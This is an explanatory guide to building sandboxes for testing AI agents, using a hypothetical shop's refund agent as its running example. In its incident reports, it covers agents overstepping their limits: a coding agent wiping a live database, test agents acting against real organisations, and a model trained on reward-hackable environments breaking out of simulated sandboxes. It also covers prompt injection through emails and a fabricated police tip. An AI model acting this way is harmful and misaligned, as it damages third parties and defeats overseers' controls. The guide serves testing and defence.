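# Designing sandboxes for testing AI systems without real-world consequences

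## What an AI sandbox is and what it keeps apart

An AI sandbox is a setting for testing an AI system, with controls that limit what can leave it and a record of what happens inside. Developers need sandboxes most for agents, which are AI models that use tools and take many steps on their own towards a goal. A chatbot only returns text, but an agent can also search files, write code, use login keys and contact outside services, as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* explains in its account of an accident in April 2026. The agent acts through tool calls, which are requests the model writes in a fixed format, such as the name of a refund function with an order number and an amount. Ordinary software around the model carries out each request and returns the result, and the model then writes its next step.

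Testers find an agent's limits by letting it exceed them, but in live use each failure harms someone. In the April accident, a coding agent called Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. It did this with one call to the cloud provider, in nine seconds. Rental firms lost reservations, and some could not find records for people arriving to collect their cars. PocketOS recovered its data two days later, according to Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company*.

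Most failures are smaller than that. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the toilet-paper retailer Who Gives A Crap suspended its customer-service agent in July 2026. A typo in an email had given a customer the new price of 48 rolls as the price of 24, and the agent confirmed the wrong price when the customer questioned it. A company also cannot count on passing the costs of such errors to the software. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* reports that Air Canada argued its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers.

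A hypothetical online shop plans to use a refund agent that reads orders, emails customers and can refund up to $200 per request, with 5,000 requests a day. A single wrong refund would hardly matter to the shop, but a fault that made the agent pay the maximum every time would cost $1 million a day. Even an error in one request per thousand would affect five customers a day. To find such faults before launch, the shop has to let the agent issue refunds, and a sandbox makes this possible without moving any money.

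### From untrusted programs to untested agents

The word "sandbox" comes from computer security. *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993) describes loading a distrusted module's code and data into a separate portion of a program's memory and modifying the code to keep the module there. *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications* (Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues, 1996) addresses the programs that web browsers opened to display downloaded documents. A malicious document could exploit a bug in the viewer and reach the user's files. The paper's tool, Janus, intercepted the viewer's requests to the operating system and allowed only those that a rule explicitly permitted. The paper uses "sandboxing", a term taken from earlier work, to mean confining a program to a restricted environment in which it can act freely.

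Goldberg and colleagues let a viewer do as it liked with its own memory as a convenience, since it could not touch the rest of the computer. People testing an AI system give the agent freedom because they want to observe what it does with it. This makes the sandbox harder to build. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes confining untrusted programs as a mature problem in software engineering. Agents are harder to confine because they need many systems and services to complete a long task, and testers cannot easily predict which tools a model will use.

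Inspect, the institute's open-source testing software, is a harness. A harness runs a test by giving the model its task, carrying out the model's tool calls and recording the results. The harness and the model sit outside the sandbox, and only the actions the model requests run inside it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the harness from the scaffold, the software that turns a model into an agent in the finished product. Testing an agent always means testing the model and scaffold together.

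Live products still use sandboxes in the older, protective sense. *Beyond Training* (2026) classes sandboxing as a safeguard for AI services in use, where the provider or the customer runs a tool in an isolated environment so that it cannot affect the broader system. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how some coding agents always work this way, with a separate copy of the files and a restricted network for each task. The same technology can be used for testing, but running a product in a sandbox is not itself a test, because it does not require anyone to choose difficult inputs or examine the results.

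### The eight parts of a sandbox

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026), from Fujitsu Research of Europe, defines an AI sandbox as a controlled, instrumented environment for testing and validating an AI system at limited risk. It must have explicit means of isolating the system, monitoring it, intervening and keeping evidence. The environment may be simulated or a supervised part of the real world. The definition excludes any setting that produces no evidence or lacks a meaningful boundary. It would therefore exclude a copy of the shop's website where staff try out the refund agent without keeping a log, as well as a thoroughly logged trial with live payment credentials.

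They write a sandbox as a set of eight parts:

S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R)

One example is a warehouse robot on a test stand. The robot's controller is the system under test (U). The environment (E) combines a model of the warehouse with a real gripper and a contained load. A separated network and a guarded work area form the boundary (B). The experimenter varies object placement and injects delays (the controllable inputs, C), while monitors (M) measure force and timing. If contact exceeds the permitted range, a safety relay trips (the intervention, I). The records (A) contain the traces, the controller version and the gripper's calibration. The stand does not represent contact with humans, which remains a residual risk (R).

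The same letters apply to the refund agent, although its sandbox contains nothing physical. U is the model with its scaffold, its tools and the shop's written instructions, all in the versions the shop plans to release. If the $200 limit is only a sentence in the instructions, it belongs to U, and the test has to find out whether the agent keeps to it. If the payment software enforces the limit, it belongs to E, and the sandbox needs a payment service that refuses larger sums in the same way.

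The rest of E is a simulated shop, with made-up orders, a mailbox and customers. A second language model can play the customers, which Anthropic says is a common need in tests of conversational agents. A stub replaces the payment service. It returns plausible answers and records each request, but changes nothing outside the sandbox. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use third-party add-on packages, replaces all external interactions, from database operations to deployment commands, with local stand-ins that return fixed responses. The agent must still decide whether to do something unsafe, and any attempt is still recorded.

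B covers everything that stops actions in the sandbox from having effects outside it. For the refund agent, that means login keys that work only on the stub, no route to the shop's real mail server, and a rule against loading real customer data. Isolation, the technical part of B, separates the sandbox from the host computer, the network and real accounts. The company PocketOS had a staging environment, a copy for trying out changes, but it was not properly separated from the live system. The agent later said it had guessed that a deletion would affect only staging, though a model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that the access tokens carried broad permissions across environments, so a wrong guess about staging could destroy live data.

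C contains everything the testers can vary, including the order histories, the customers' moods, a payment service that times out, and an email with hidden instructions addressed to the agent. Singh and colleagues distinguish C from the cases that testers actually run. If every simulated customer was polite, the tests don't show how the agent handles angry ones, even if the testers could easily have simulated them.

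M has to record both what the agent wrote and what changed. Anthropic calls these the transcript and the outcome. In its example, an agent says it has booked a flight, but the database may hold no reservation. The refund agent could likewise email a customer that the money is on its way without having called the payment service, and a monitor that read only the emails would count this as a success. I includes a stop switch, a limit on refunds per run and a way to reset the shop to its starting state.

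A is the material left for a reviewer afterwards: transcripts, the final state of the ledger, and the versions of the model, the instructions and the stubs. Gaps in this material can make good measurements useless. In the robot example, a complete record of forces may not support any claim about safe contact if the calibration file is missing. The shop would have a similar problem if it had a perfect log but no record of which instructions the agent had been given.

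R covers both harm that could still cross the boundary and conditions that the test left out. If the refund agent's model runs on another company's servers, every test message goes there, along with any real address left among the made-up orders. Fraudsters will also think of tricks that no tester wrote down. If the team records these gaps honestly under R, it will know what the next stage of testing has to deal with.

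### Neighbouring kinds of test

Several other tools are called sandboxes or serve some of the same purposes. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. It is good for comparing models on a narrow skill but gives no evidence about behaviour outside its protocol. Singh and colleagues discuss WebArena and ToolSandbox, two test suites in which agents operate self-hosted websites and simulated tools. High scores there support the claim that an agent completes tasks with the permissions it had in the test. Under their rule for judging evidence, the scores give no support to the claim that the agent is safe with real accounts, because the tests don't check whether permission controls would contain it there.

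Unlike a fixed list of tasks, a simulator models a world that reacts to what the system does. Developers can repeat and vary an experiment at low risk, but a simulator alone cannot assure them that the real world reacts in the same way. For example, simulated customers might accept a refusal that real ones would dispute for weeks. A digital twin narrows the gap between simulation and reality for one asset, such as a production line, by linking a virtual copy to it through data flows. Engineers can use the copy to replay past operation and try out changes. However, attackers could exploit the link, and even a faithful copy does not by itself establish that a deployment is safe.

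Cyber ranges are contained networks for practising attack and defence. They show how an intrusion unfolds and whether the defenders notice it, but a range without real or simulated machinery cannot show the physical damage an attack could cause. For the refund agent, a range might show that a hostile email can take control of the mailbox, but it would not show whether ordinary customers receive the right amount.

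A regulatory sandbox, by contrast, is a scheme in which an authority supervises limited testing of a product, sometimes on real users. The regulator learns how the product works, and the company gets a documented process. Participation does not validate the product technically or prove that it complies with the law. Despite the name, mistakes can have real consequences, because the users may be real.

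Singh and colleagues sort AI sandboxes into five overlapping types: simulation-based, digital-twin, adversarial or security, regulatory, and agent-based. The first four add a boundary, monitors and records to the related approaches just described. An agent-based sandbox is an interactive world of tools, websites and accounts in which a software agent can make long chains of decisions. Its typical weakness is that it omits the legal, privacy and security consequences of those decisions. The refund agent needs this type of sandbox, which also becomes adversarial once testers send the agent hostile emails. Combining types can fill a gap in the evidence, but every connection between them may open a path across the boundary. For example, a live feed of orders would make the fake shop more realistic but would also bring real customers' data into it.

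### Sandboxes over the life of a product

A product needs different sandboxes as it develops. Singh and colleagues describe evaluation as a series of stages, each dropping one simplifying assumption. In a simulation, unlike a fixed benchmark, the system's actions affect what it encounters next. Later stages connect the deployed software, then real devices. A supervised field trial adds real operating conditions, where the system has restricted authority but can cause direct harm. Later stages supplement the earlier ones. Testers cannot reconstruct an unlogged software fault from a field trial or determine how fast a hardware relay responds from a repeatable simulation.

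Their sequence suits robots and industrial controllers. For a software product like the refund agent, the stages follow the product's development more closely, and testing can start before much of it is built. Anthropic considers evaluations useful at any stage of an agent's life. It finds early ones especially useful for making a team specify what success means, since two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about how the agent should treat an unusual case. Customers and service staff will have views on those cases too. The table shows one workable arrangement for the refund agent. It includes shadow mode, in which a system runs on real inputs while its outputs are recorded but not acted on, and staged release, in which the system first receives real authority over a small share of cases.

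| Stage | Kind of sandbox | What is real | What is simulated | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Acted-out trial, with a person or rough prototype in the agent's role | Participants and their reactions | The agent, orders and money | Customers, service staff, designers |
| Implementation | Agent-based sandbox with stubs | The model, its instructions and its scaffold | Customers, orders, emails and payments | Developers; service staff who write and check cases |
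| Pre-release | Agent-based and adversarial sandbox | The version intended for release; human testers | Orders, payments and email delivery | Security testers, service staff, recruited customers, outside reviewers |
| Limited release | Supervised real-world trial: shadow mode, then staged release | Customers and their requests; in staged release, also emails and refunds | In shadow mode, the effects of the agent's actions; in staged release, nothing | A small share of customers; staff who can stop the agent; a regulator, where a scheme applies |
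| Full use | Live monitoring, with a separate sandbox for new versions and past failures | Everything in the live service; in the sandbox, the new version | In the sandbox, customers, orders, emails and payments | All customers, through complaints and appeals; service staff, developers and outside reviewers |

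## Deciding what the test must show and what it must not touch

Before the shop builds a sandbox for its refund agent, the team should write a short plan that states what the test should show, what it could damage, who accepts the remaining risk, and when testing must stop. The team should first decide what the test should show, because that determines which parts of the real shop the sandbox has to imitate. A team that starts by copying systems will probably copy whatever is easiest, and may find later that none of it is relevant to what they need to test.

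### Stating the claim

Singh and colleagues propose a standard form for a claim: in sandbox S, under assumptions Λ (lambda), with interventions I and measurements M, the system U had property P over the scenarios the testers ran, subject to a qualification Q about uncertainty and validity. Most of these letters come from their eight-part description of a sandbox. The form separates this result from D, the conclusion someone wants to draw about live use. The result supports D only as far as the assumptions justify the inference.

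For the refund agent, a completed claim might read: in the simulated shop, with a stop switch and every payment checked against the sum owed, this version of the agent overpaid nobody in 1,000 scripted requests. Q would be that all the requests were in English, and that 1,000 runs would probably miss a fault that occurs once in 5,000. D is that the agent will not overpay real customers. The completed claim still falls well short of D, since a shop handling 5,000 requests a day would meet such a fault about once a day.

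P has to be something that two people would measure in the same way. "The agent treats customers fairly" is too vague, but the team can break it into several properties, such as paying the same sum for the same damage regardless of the customer's tone.

A change to the product can make a claim easier to support. If the payment software refuses any refund above $200, the shop can claim that no single refund will exceed $200 without showing anything about the model's judgement. Singh and colleagues accept such claims, but the safeguard then needs its own evidence, and it must not rely on the component it guards. A check that refunds stay within the order's price would fail this condition if the agent could edit the price. The $200 limit also doesn't prevent thousands of smaller wrong refunds, so the team still needs the claim about overpayment.

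Most claims about live use need several kinds of support at once. Singh and colleagues grade each kind as absent, weak, moderate or strong, and cap the claim at the lowest grade:

L(D) = min e(d), for every d in Rel(D)

Here Rel(D) is the set of supports whose individual failure would invalidate the argument, and e(d) is the grade of support d. If the shop has complete logs and a repeatable test but has never sent the agent a hostile email, more runs of the same test will not improve a claim about fraud. The rule only limits what a reader may infer. It does not give a probability of safety, and strong grades for every support would not prove that the supports are jointly sufficient. Testers may not drop a support because its grade is inconvenient, which is easier to follow if they list the supports before they have results.

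### Six assumptions behind the claim

Λ covers six kinds of assumption, and each could fail for the refund agent. Fidelity assumptions specify which features of the real setting the sandbox reproduces. The payment stub might answer every request at once, but the real service sometimes makes a payment and then times out before confirming it. An agent that looked reliable with the stub could retry after the timeout and pay the customer twice. Coverage assumptions specify which events the testers ran and where they placed attackers. The shop may have tried dozens of hostile emails but never a hostile instruction in an order's delivery notes, which the agent also reads.

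Observability is about facts that the monitors cannot recover. If the ledger records only the day's total, it won't show that two customers received each other's refunds, because the total is still correct. Containment assumptions limit the harm the test can cause. They fail if a developer connects the mailbox to the real mail server to check how the emails look and forgets to disconnect it.

Transfer is the step from the scenarios in the test to those in live use. Suppose the sandbox reproduces the shop faithfully, but all its scenarios come from the spring. In January, many requests come from people returning gifts, who didn't place the order and don't hold the card that paid for it. Governance assumptions specify who may review the records and how their findings affect the decision. If the manager who promised the launch date also writes the report, the failed scenarios may be left out.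 Singh and colleagues warn that such an omission can change the apparent scope of a result even if every remaining record is authentic.

A written list also helps the team see what to repair. After a double refund in live use, the team would know to check the stub's timing and could correct it without discarding the rest of its evidence.

### What the test could damage

The stakes in testing an agent can include money, personal data, messages to outsiders, third-party systems, physical objects and people, the organisation's reputation, and the testers themselves. The team can remove each stake from the test, simulate it, cap the possible loss, or accept the risk.

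Removing a stake is easy, leaves the least to go wrong, and suits anything the claim does not depend on. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which is voluntary US government guidance, applies the same principle of least privilege, under which an agent should have access only to the information, systems and tools its task requires.

Simulation takes more work, since someone has to build the imitation and show that it is good enough. It is the natural choice for testing what the agent decides to do about the stake, as with refunds. It also works for far more dangerous behaviour. In September 2026 AISI, the British institute, reported that in simulations OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models.

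A cap allows real effects up to a fixed limit. It makes sense when an imitation would leave out what is being tested and the tester can tolerate or undo the worst case. The warehouse robot's test stand, with its real gripper and contained load, is an example. Its safety relay must work independently of the software under test. Singh and colleagues observe that a software stop is not an independent boundary if it waits in the same blocked queue as the robot's other commands.

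Accepting a risk is reasonable if the possible harm is small and falls on people who have agreed to bear it. The shop may risk its own money, but it cannot accept a risk for a courier company or a customer who has never heard of the test. Asking the people affected is part of the next stage of design.

Reversibility is a good way to decide between otherwise equal choices. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* reports that agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain advise organisations to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency. Their advice is about agents in use, but it applies at least as well to tests, where people provoke failures on purpose. The case for simulation is even stronger for emails than for payments, because a shop can sometimes recover a wrong payment but cannot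 make someone unread a message. A message can also do harm long before anyone notices. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security firm Mitiga, Anthropic said that a fabricated tip from one of its models to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days.

Personal data needs care because real orders are convenient test material. Deleting the names does not make the orders safe. Singh and colleagues list linkage with other information as a risk that remains after de-identification, and one unusual purchase delivered to a small village may be enough to identify the buyer. Hostile inputs add to the danger. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let a specially written email expose sensitive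 data without the user doing anything. If the shop tested such emails on an agent with access to real orders, a successful attack could be a real data breach.

The table gives one set of choices for the refund agent's sandbox before release.

| Stake | What the test could do | Choice | Why | What the choice leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Pay refunds that the shop does not owe | Simulate, with a payment stub and no live key | Refund decisions are the subject of the claim | Bank delays and disputed payments |
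| Personal data | Expose customers' addresses and purchases | Remove, and invent the orders | The agent needs plausible orders, which need not belong to real people | Oddities that nobody thought to invent |
| Messages to outsiders | Mislead or insult real people | Simulate, with a mailbox that delivers nothing outside | Nobody can recall an email once someone has read it | How real customers would respond |
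| Third-party systems | Flood a courier's tracking service; send test messages to the model's provider | Simulate the courier; accept the provider, with a spending cap | The agent needs tracking answers and cannot run without its model | The provider receives every test message |
| Physical effects | Make the warehouse ship or hold goods | Remove the link to the warehouse | The claim does not concern shipping | Faults in that link |
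| Reputation | Embarrass the shop if a transcript leaks | Accept | Concealing failures would spoil the evidence | Bad publicity |
| Testers | Expose staff to hours of abusive messages | Cap the hours, and let anyone stop | People have to judge some of the replies | Some strain on staff |

These choices change as the product moves towards release. Shadow mode requires real orders, so the shop must accept some risk to personal data and restrict who can read the records and for how long. In a staged release, the shop replaces simulated money with real money, up to a cap. If the agent handled one request in a hundred and issued no more than one refund per request, it could pay out at most 50 refunds of $200, or $10,000, a day. At each step, Singh and colleagues want the team to state which new assumption it is testing and which controls it has added.

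### Ordinary use, limits and maximum capability

How strong the boundary must be depends on what the testers ask the system to do. In a test of ordinary performance, the refund agent receives the usual mix of requests and the team counts how often it acts correctly. The arrangements in the table should be enough for this, because although the agent will make mistakes, the test gives it no particular reason to look for a way around its tools.

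Tests of limits do give the agent such reasons. The team might combine a damaged item worth $350, an instruction to compensate damage in full, and the $200 limit, then see whether the agent splits the refund into two payments. It could also give the agent an impossible task, such as refunding an order that does not exist, or hostile inputs, such as forged receipts and emails with hidden instructions. Qi and colleagues point out that a minor mistake early in an agent's run can cascade into high-impact actions. A tester who plants a mistake therefore cannot be sure how the run will end.

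Impossible tasks need particular care. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which a faulty prompt led some agents to believe that they could not solve the task within its permitted scope. The institute sees good reason to think that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods. The faulty prompt does not fully explain why agents went out of bounds, since in some runs they did so even though they had the instructions they needed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle. The shop can still set impossible tasks if it does so knowingly. It should mark each scenario as solvable or unsolvable and write down the correct response to the unsolvable ones, such as passing the case to a member of staff.

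The boundary now has to hold against an agent that may be searching for another route or following an attacker's orders, so instructing the agent to stay inside is not enough. The sandbox should have no open network connection, and a monitor should be able to block an action before it runs. If a second AI model plays the fraudster, it should be inside the boundary too. NIST, NSA and CISA advise using AI systems to attack controls only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems.

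A test of maximum capability measures the most a model can do, often in a dangerous skill such as breaking into computers. Testers switch off the filters that normally block harmful requests, because a blocked request would hide the ability. This removes a layer of protection during the tasks the developer built it for. According to Anthropic, cyber tests favour persistence and creativity in working around obstacles, and testers run them many thousands of times, so even rare behaviour can appear. In AISI's July test, with filters off and internet access deliberately allowed, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

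After incidents in which its models reached real systems, Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment when it needed several layers of defence. It now asks partners to run cyber tests without internet access by default. If a test of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its scope.

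Some of the most dangerous tests don't need real systems. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating. It then ran the model through scenarios in which another language model made up the result of every tool call. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated infrastructure, including third parties' infrastructure. This method is safer but less realistic, because a simulated computer may respond to an attack in ways that a real one would not.

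Anthropic also asks that every prompt in a cyber test state the scope as an instruction, for example that the model should not access the internet. A statement that the model has no access may be false, as it was in the company's own incidents. Adding such instructions is harder for the refund agent, because warnings that appear only in the test would change the system being tested. When testing ordinary use and limits, the shop should keep the instructions it plans to release and rely on the sandbox boundary to prevent real-world effects.

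The shop has little reason to measure its model's hacking skills. Turning off the $200 limit in the payment stub would be more useful, because the amount the agent then pays would show how much the product depends on that one safeguard.

### Approval and stop conditions

A risk assessment should come before the first run. The American agencies recommend starting only when leadership is satisfied with the risk, and one assessment can cover several runs, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. CISA says the guidance is aimed particularly at unreleased, cutting-edge agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* ("SI", or super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). A shop can therefore reasonably scale the procedure down.

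The product manager should be able to approve ordinary tests with stubs once a colleague has checked the table of stakes. Tests of limits need approval from the people responsible for security and customer data. Switching off a model developer's filters needs approval from both senior leadership and the developer. Whoever signs should be accountable for any damage and should not have a bonus that depends on the launch date.

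The shop's approval should also specify the model version, tools and network access it covers, and lapse when any of them changes. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, but did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

The team has to set its stop conditions in advance because it may have no time to discuss them later. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. People also explain warnings away. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some valid warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

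NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, with software to enforce it automatically. The Vanguard USA lists unintended activity, failed controls, and monitor outages or tampering as the triggers for a shutdown. A test team has to adapt the first trigger, since it often hopes to observe unintended activity. If the refund agent pays a simulated fraudster, the monitor should record the payment and let the run continue. If the agent tries to contact an outside address, the software should end the run and alert someone. A live payment key inside the sandbox should halt every run, even if no agent has used it. The agencies call such an event a near-miss because it caused no incident but carried a foreseeable risk of one. All runs should also pause when the monitor stops recording, because they would carry risk without producing evidence.

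The agencies count actions that result from a hostile prompt as instructed, so they do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. The shop's stop conditions should cover these actions too, because an email that reaches a real customer does the same damage whether the agent sent it unprompted or on a fraudster's instructions.

Testing can also stop because it has answered the question. AISI's open-source tool optstop keeps an evaluation running where uncertainty is high and ends it where the estimates are precise or stable enough. The team should choose the required precision before the first run, or it will be tempted to stop as soon as the results look good.

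## Trying out a product before it is built, with the people it will affect

The shop can learn a lot about its refund agent before anyone writes code for it. It needs some invented orders, a few people to play customers, and a person or a rough prototype in the agent's place. Nothing at this stage can send an email or move money, so the boundary takes little work to set up, and the design is easy to change. The results can help the shop judge the rules it plans to give the agent and how people react to them, but they are poor evidence of how reliably the finished agent will behave.

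### Four tests that need no finished product

In a paper role-play, one person reads out a customer's message and another plays the agent, using only the shop's draft instructions and a printed order. Whenever the second person has to guess, the team has found a gap in the instructions. For example, if a customer bought three shirts for the price of two and returns one, the instructions may not specify whether the shop owes her a third of what she paid or nothing.

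Paper exercises can also reveal consequences that the designers had not considered. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (2026) describes two workshops, with eight and six members of the public, including priests, journalists and retirees. In one activity, participants continued a story about waking up to find that something extraordinary or awful had happened with an AI agent. They didn't need to know how a language model works to do this. However, people may act differently in a real dispute, and a human player cannot show how a model would respond to the same instructions. Paying eight people $20 an hour for a two-hour session costs $320, and preparation takes perhaps a day of staff time.

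In a Wizard-of-Oz test, participants use what looks like a working AI system while a person, the wizard, writes some or all of its replies. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), which applies the method to customer service, traces the term to J. F. Kelley around 1980, though researchers had run similar experiments earlier. Kelley was developing a calendar program that accepted typed English. At first he produced every response himself, then he gradually replaced his work with code. The shop could do the same by letting a prototype take over simple requests while a member of staff still answers disputed ones.

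The equipment is simple. For *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026), researchers told 14 people that they were using an AI assistant to explore a data dashboard. In fact a researcher, the "wizard", played the assistant by watching each participant's shared screen and sending messages through Zoom's chat, sometimes editing drafts from an OpenAI model. Sessions lasted 45 to 60 minutes at $20 an hour, so pay came to at most $280. The wizard's time adds to the cost, including time to practice behaving consistently. The two wizards in *An Exploratory Study on How AI Awareness Impacts Human-AI Design Collaboration* (2025) rehearsed four complete trials of each condition. The shop should also record what the wizard does, as in *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (2025), where software turned the wizard's typing into speech and logged every message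 with its time.

A wizard can make mistakes on purpose. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2025) had 20 people book holiday rentals or shop online through a mock agent. The six tasks included ambiguous requests, errors and high-risk steps. The shop's wizard could refund the wrong item to see whether the customer notices and how she tries to correct it. The method cannot measure the agent's own error rate, because a careful wizard recognises sarcasm and ignores an email that orders a refund for everyone, while a model might do neither.

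The wizard can also tell participants that a person is playing the AI. This avoids deceiving them and works well for questions about the rules, but people may be more patient with someone they know to be human.

A rough prototype is the first test that can show the model's own mistakes. It could consist of a general-purpose model, the draft instructions and 50 invented cases, with no tools connected. Service staff should write down the right answer to each case before they see the model's. The team could learn a lot from ten failures, but passing all 50 cases would be only weak evidence that the model is reliable. Without tools, the prototype cannot make payment errors, so testing for those requires simulated services. Model fees for 50 short cases are trivial, so nearly all the cost is a few days' work by a developer and the staff who write the cases.

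Finally, the shop can invite outsiders to make the prototype fail, which is called red teaming. *Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2025) describes a two-hour event, centred on the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, at which 42 invited specialists tried to extract copyrighted text from AI models. The organisers mixed professions and career stages within each of four teams to get varied attacks. Paying the participants $20 an hour would have cost $1,680, though such specialists normally charge far more.

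*Reality Check* (2025) argues that members of the public with no training in attacking AI systems can also find failures and unplanned uses that experts may not anticipate, for instance in another language or culture. Red teaming shows that a failure is possible but not how often it will occur, because attackers choose their attempts and don't write like ordinary customers.

### A public trial with three levels of testing

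The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), combines attacks with ordinary use. The pilot of ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) tested applications at three levels. Model testing used scripted prompts. In red teaming, people tried to break an application's rules, and in field testing, they used it as they might in everyday life. Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. The tasks were to discuss a television series without spoilers, plan meals and plan trips.

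*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the red teaming from the organisers' side. It took place online in September and October 2024, was open to any adult living in the United States, and enrolled 457 people. NIST (2025) asked them afterwards how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked, how much effort it took to cause a failure and whether the failure was obvious. It also asked about harmful results outside the set scenario, which a form that only counted successes would have missed. Field testers rated the answers and were also asked to predict what they would do, such as whether they would cook the recommended meal.

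*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) analysed three of the pairings of application and task, using the perceptions of 51 red teamers and 19 field testers and expert labels on 196 sessions. The meal planner scored 6.30 in scripted tests, 3.39 in red teaming and 2.80 in field testing, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher means riskier. The scripted score may be higher because users missed faults that the experts saw, because the application handles single scripted prompts badly, or because the scripts don't resemble real requests. The scripted score also came from a small sample.

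In the field tests, experts and users noticed different things. Experts rated the meal planner riskier than its users did (3.56 against 2.03), but users gave the television application a worse score than experts did (5.00 against 3.58). Those users reported no spoilers, but they found the answers unhelpful and incomplete. The two groups answered different questions, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Still, the shop would do well to have a customer and a member of its service staff judge the same conversation.

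The pilot was also much smaller in field testing, the level closest to real life. NIST had expected field testing to supply a large number of human interactions, but only 19 people took part, too few to represent the public. NIST has continued with the approach and published a manual for planning such evaluations in September 2026.

### Choosing participants and finding who is missing

The easiest people to recruit are colleagues and regular customers, who already know how the shop works. To find others, the team can follow one refund from complaint to payment and list everyone who gains, loses or has to do something along the way. The list for the refund agent might look like this:

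| Group | Whom to invite | What they may notice | What the session needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Customers seeking refunds, including first-time buyers | A refusal that sounds final when an appeal is possible | Requests in their own words |
| People affected who never use the agent | Couriers; people who received gifts | Blame for missing parcels; refunds that reveal a gift's price | Invitations beyond the customer list |
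| Staff who handle its errors | Service staff and bookkeepers | Cases that reach them without the history they need | Paid working time, with no manager in the room |
| Speakers of less-served languages | Customers whose language is rare in the model's training text, or who mix languages | Misread complaints; a colder tone | An interpreter, and cases that native speakers wrote |
| Disabled people | Customers who use screen readers, dictation or plain language | A demand for a photo that a blind customer cannot easily take | Their own equipment and enough time |
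| Domain experts | Specialists in consumer law and payment fraud | Unlawful refusals; tricks that thieves already use | A fee near their usual rate |

Random recruitment will often miss the smaller groups. If 2% of customers used a screen reader, a random group of 20 would have a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of including none of them. The shop would need to recruit 149 people for a 95% chance of including at least one. But if these customers asked for refunds as often as everyone else, they would send about 100 requests a day. Inviting two or three of them directly is much less work than recruiting that many people at random.

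To see who is missing, the team can list the groups down the side of a sheet and the sessions across the top, then enter how many people from each group attended. An empty row is a gap in the evidence, and the team should list it under residual risk (the R in the description of the sandbox) until they fill it. The sheet only covers groups that somebody thought of, so the team should also read old complaints and abandoned chats, and ask every participant who else should be included.

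Test cases that mention a group of people are no substitute for testing with members of that group. One of NIST's scripted trip-planning prompts mentions a friend in a wheelchair, which tests whether the application gives useful travel advice but not whether a disabled person can use the application. Professional testers don't represent every group either. The 15 practitioners interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) were between 20 and 35 years old. That is a small sample, but a company that relied on a similar team would get no feedback from retired people.

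People who decline to take part may have the strongest objections. After student workshops on university AI policy, *Participatory, not Punitive* (2026) also interviewed two students who had declined to join because of their views on AI or scheduling conflicts. The shop should also phone a few customers who want nothing to do with an AI agent, because the agent will receive their emails after launch.

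Those who do come need some preparation. *Configuring AI for Exploratory Learning* (2026) argues that participants need resources for reasoning about AI as well as a chance to react to a proposed system. The shop could show them one good and one bad conversation and explain that the same request may get different answers on different days. It should ask about their worries before showing them these conversations. The researchers tracked when each idea came up so that they could separate participants' initial concerns from their reactions to the example.

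### Consent, pay and distressing material

Before agreeing, participants should know what they will do, what the team will record, who will read it and how to leave. If a wizard drafts replies with a commercial model, the consent form should name the model's provider among the readers.

A secret wizard complicates consent, because full disclosure would spoil the test. In *An Exploratory Study on How AI Awareness Impacts Human-AI Design Collaboration*, participants signed consent forms at the start and learned about the wizards only after the last session. Liang and colleagues obtained approval from an ethics board and explained the set-up to participants at the end. A shop is unlikely to have such a board, but someone outside the project can review the plan. The consent form can warn participants that the team will withhold one detail until the end, and participants should be free to withdraw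 their data once they learn it. Customers of the live service have not agreed to any of this, so the shop should not try a secret wizard on them.

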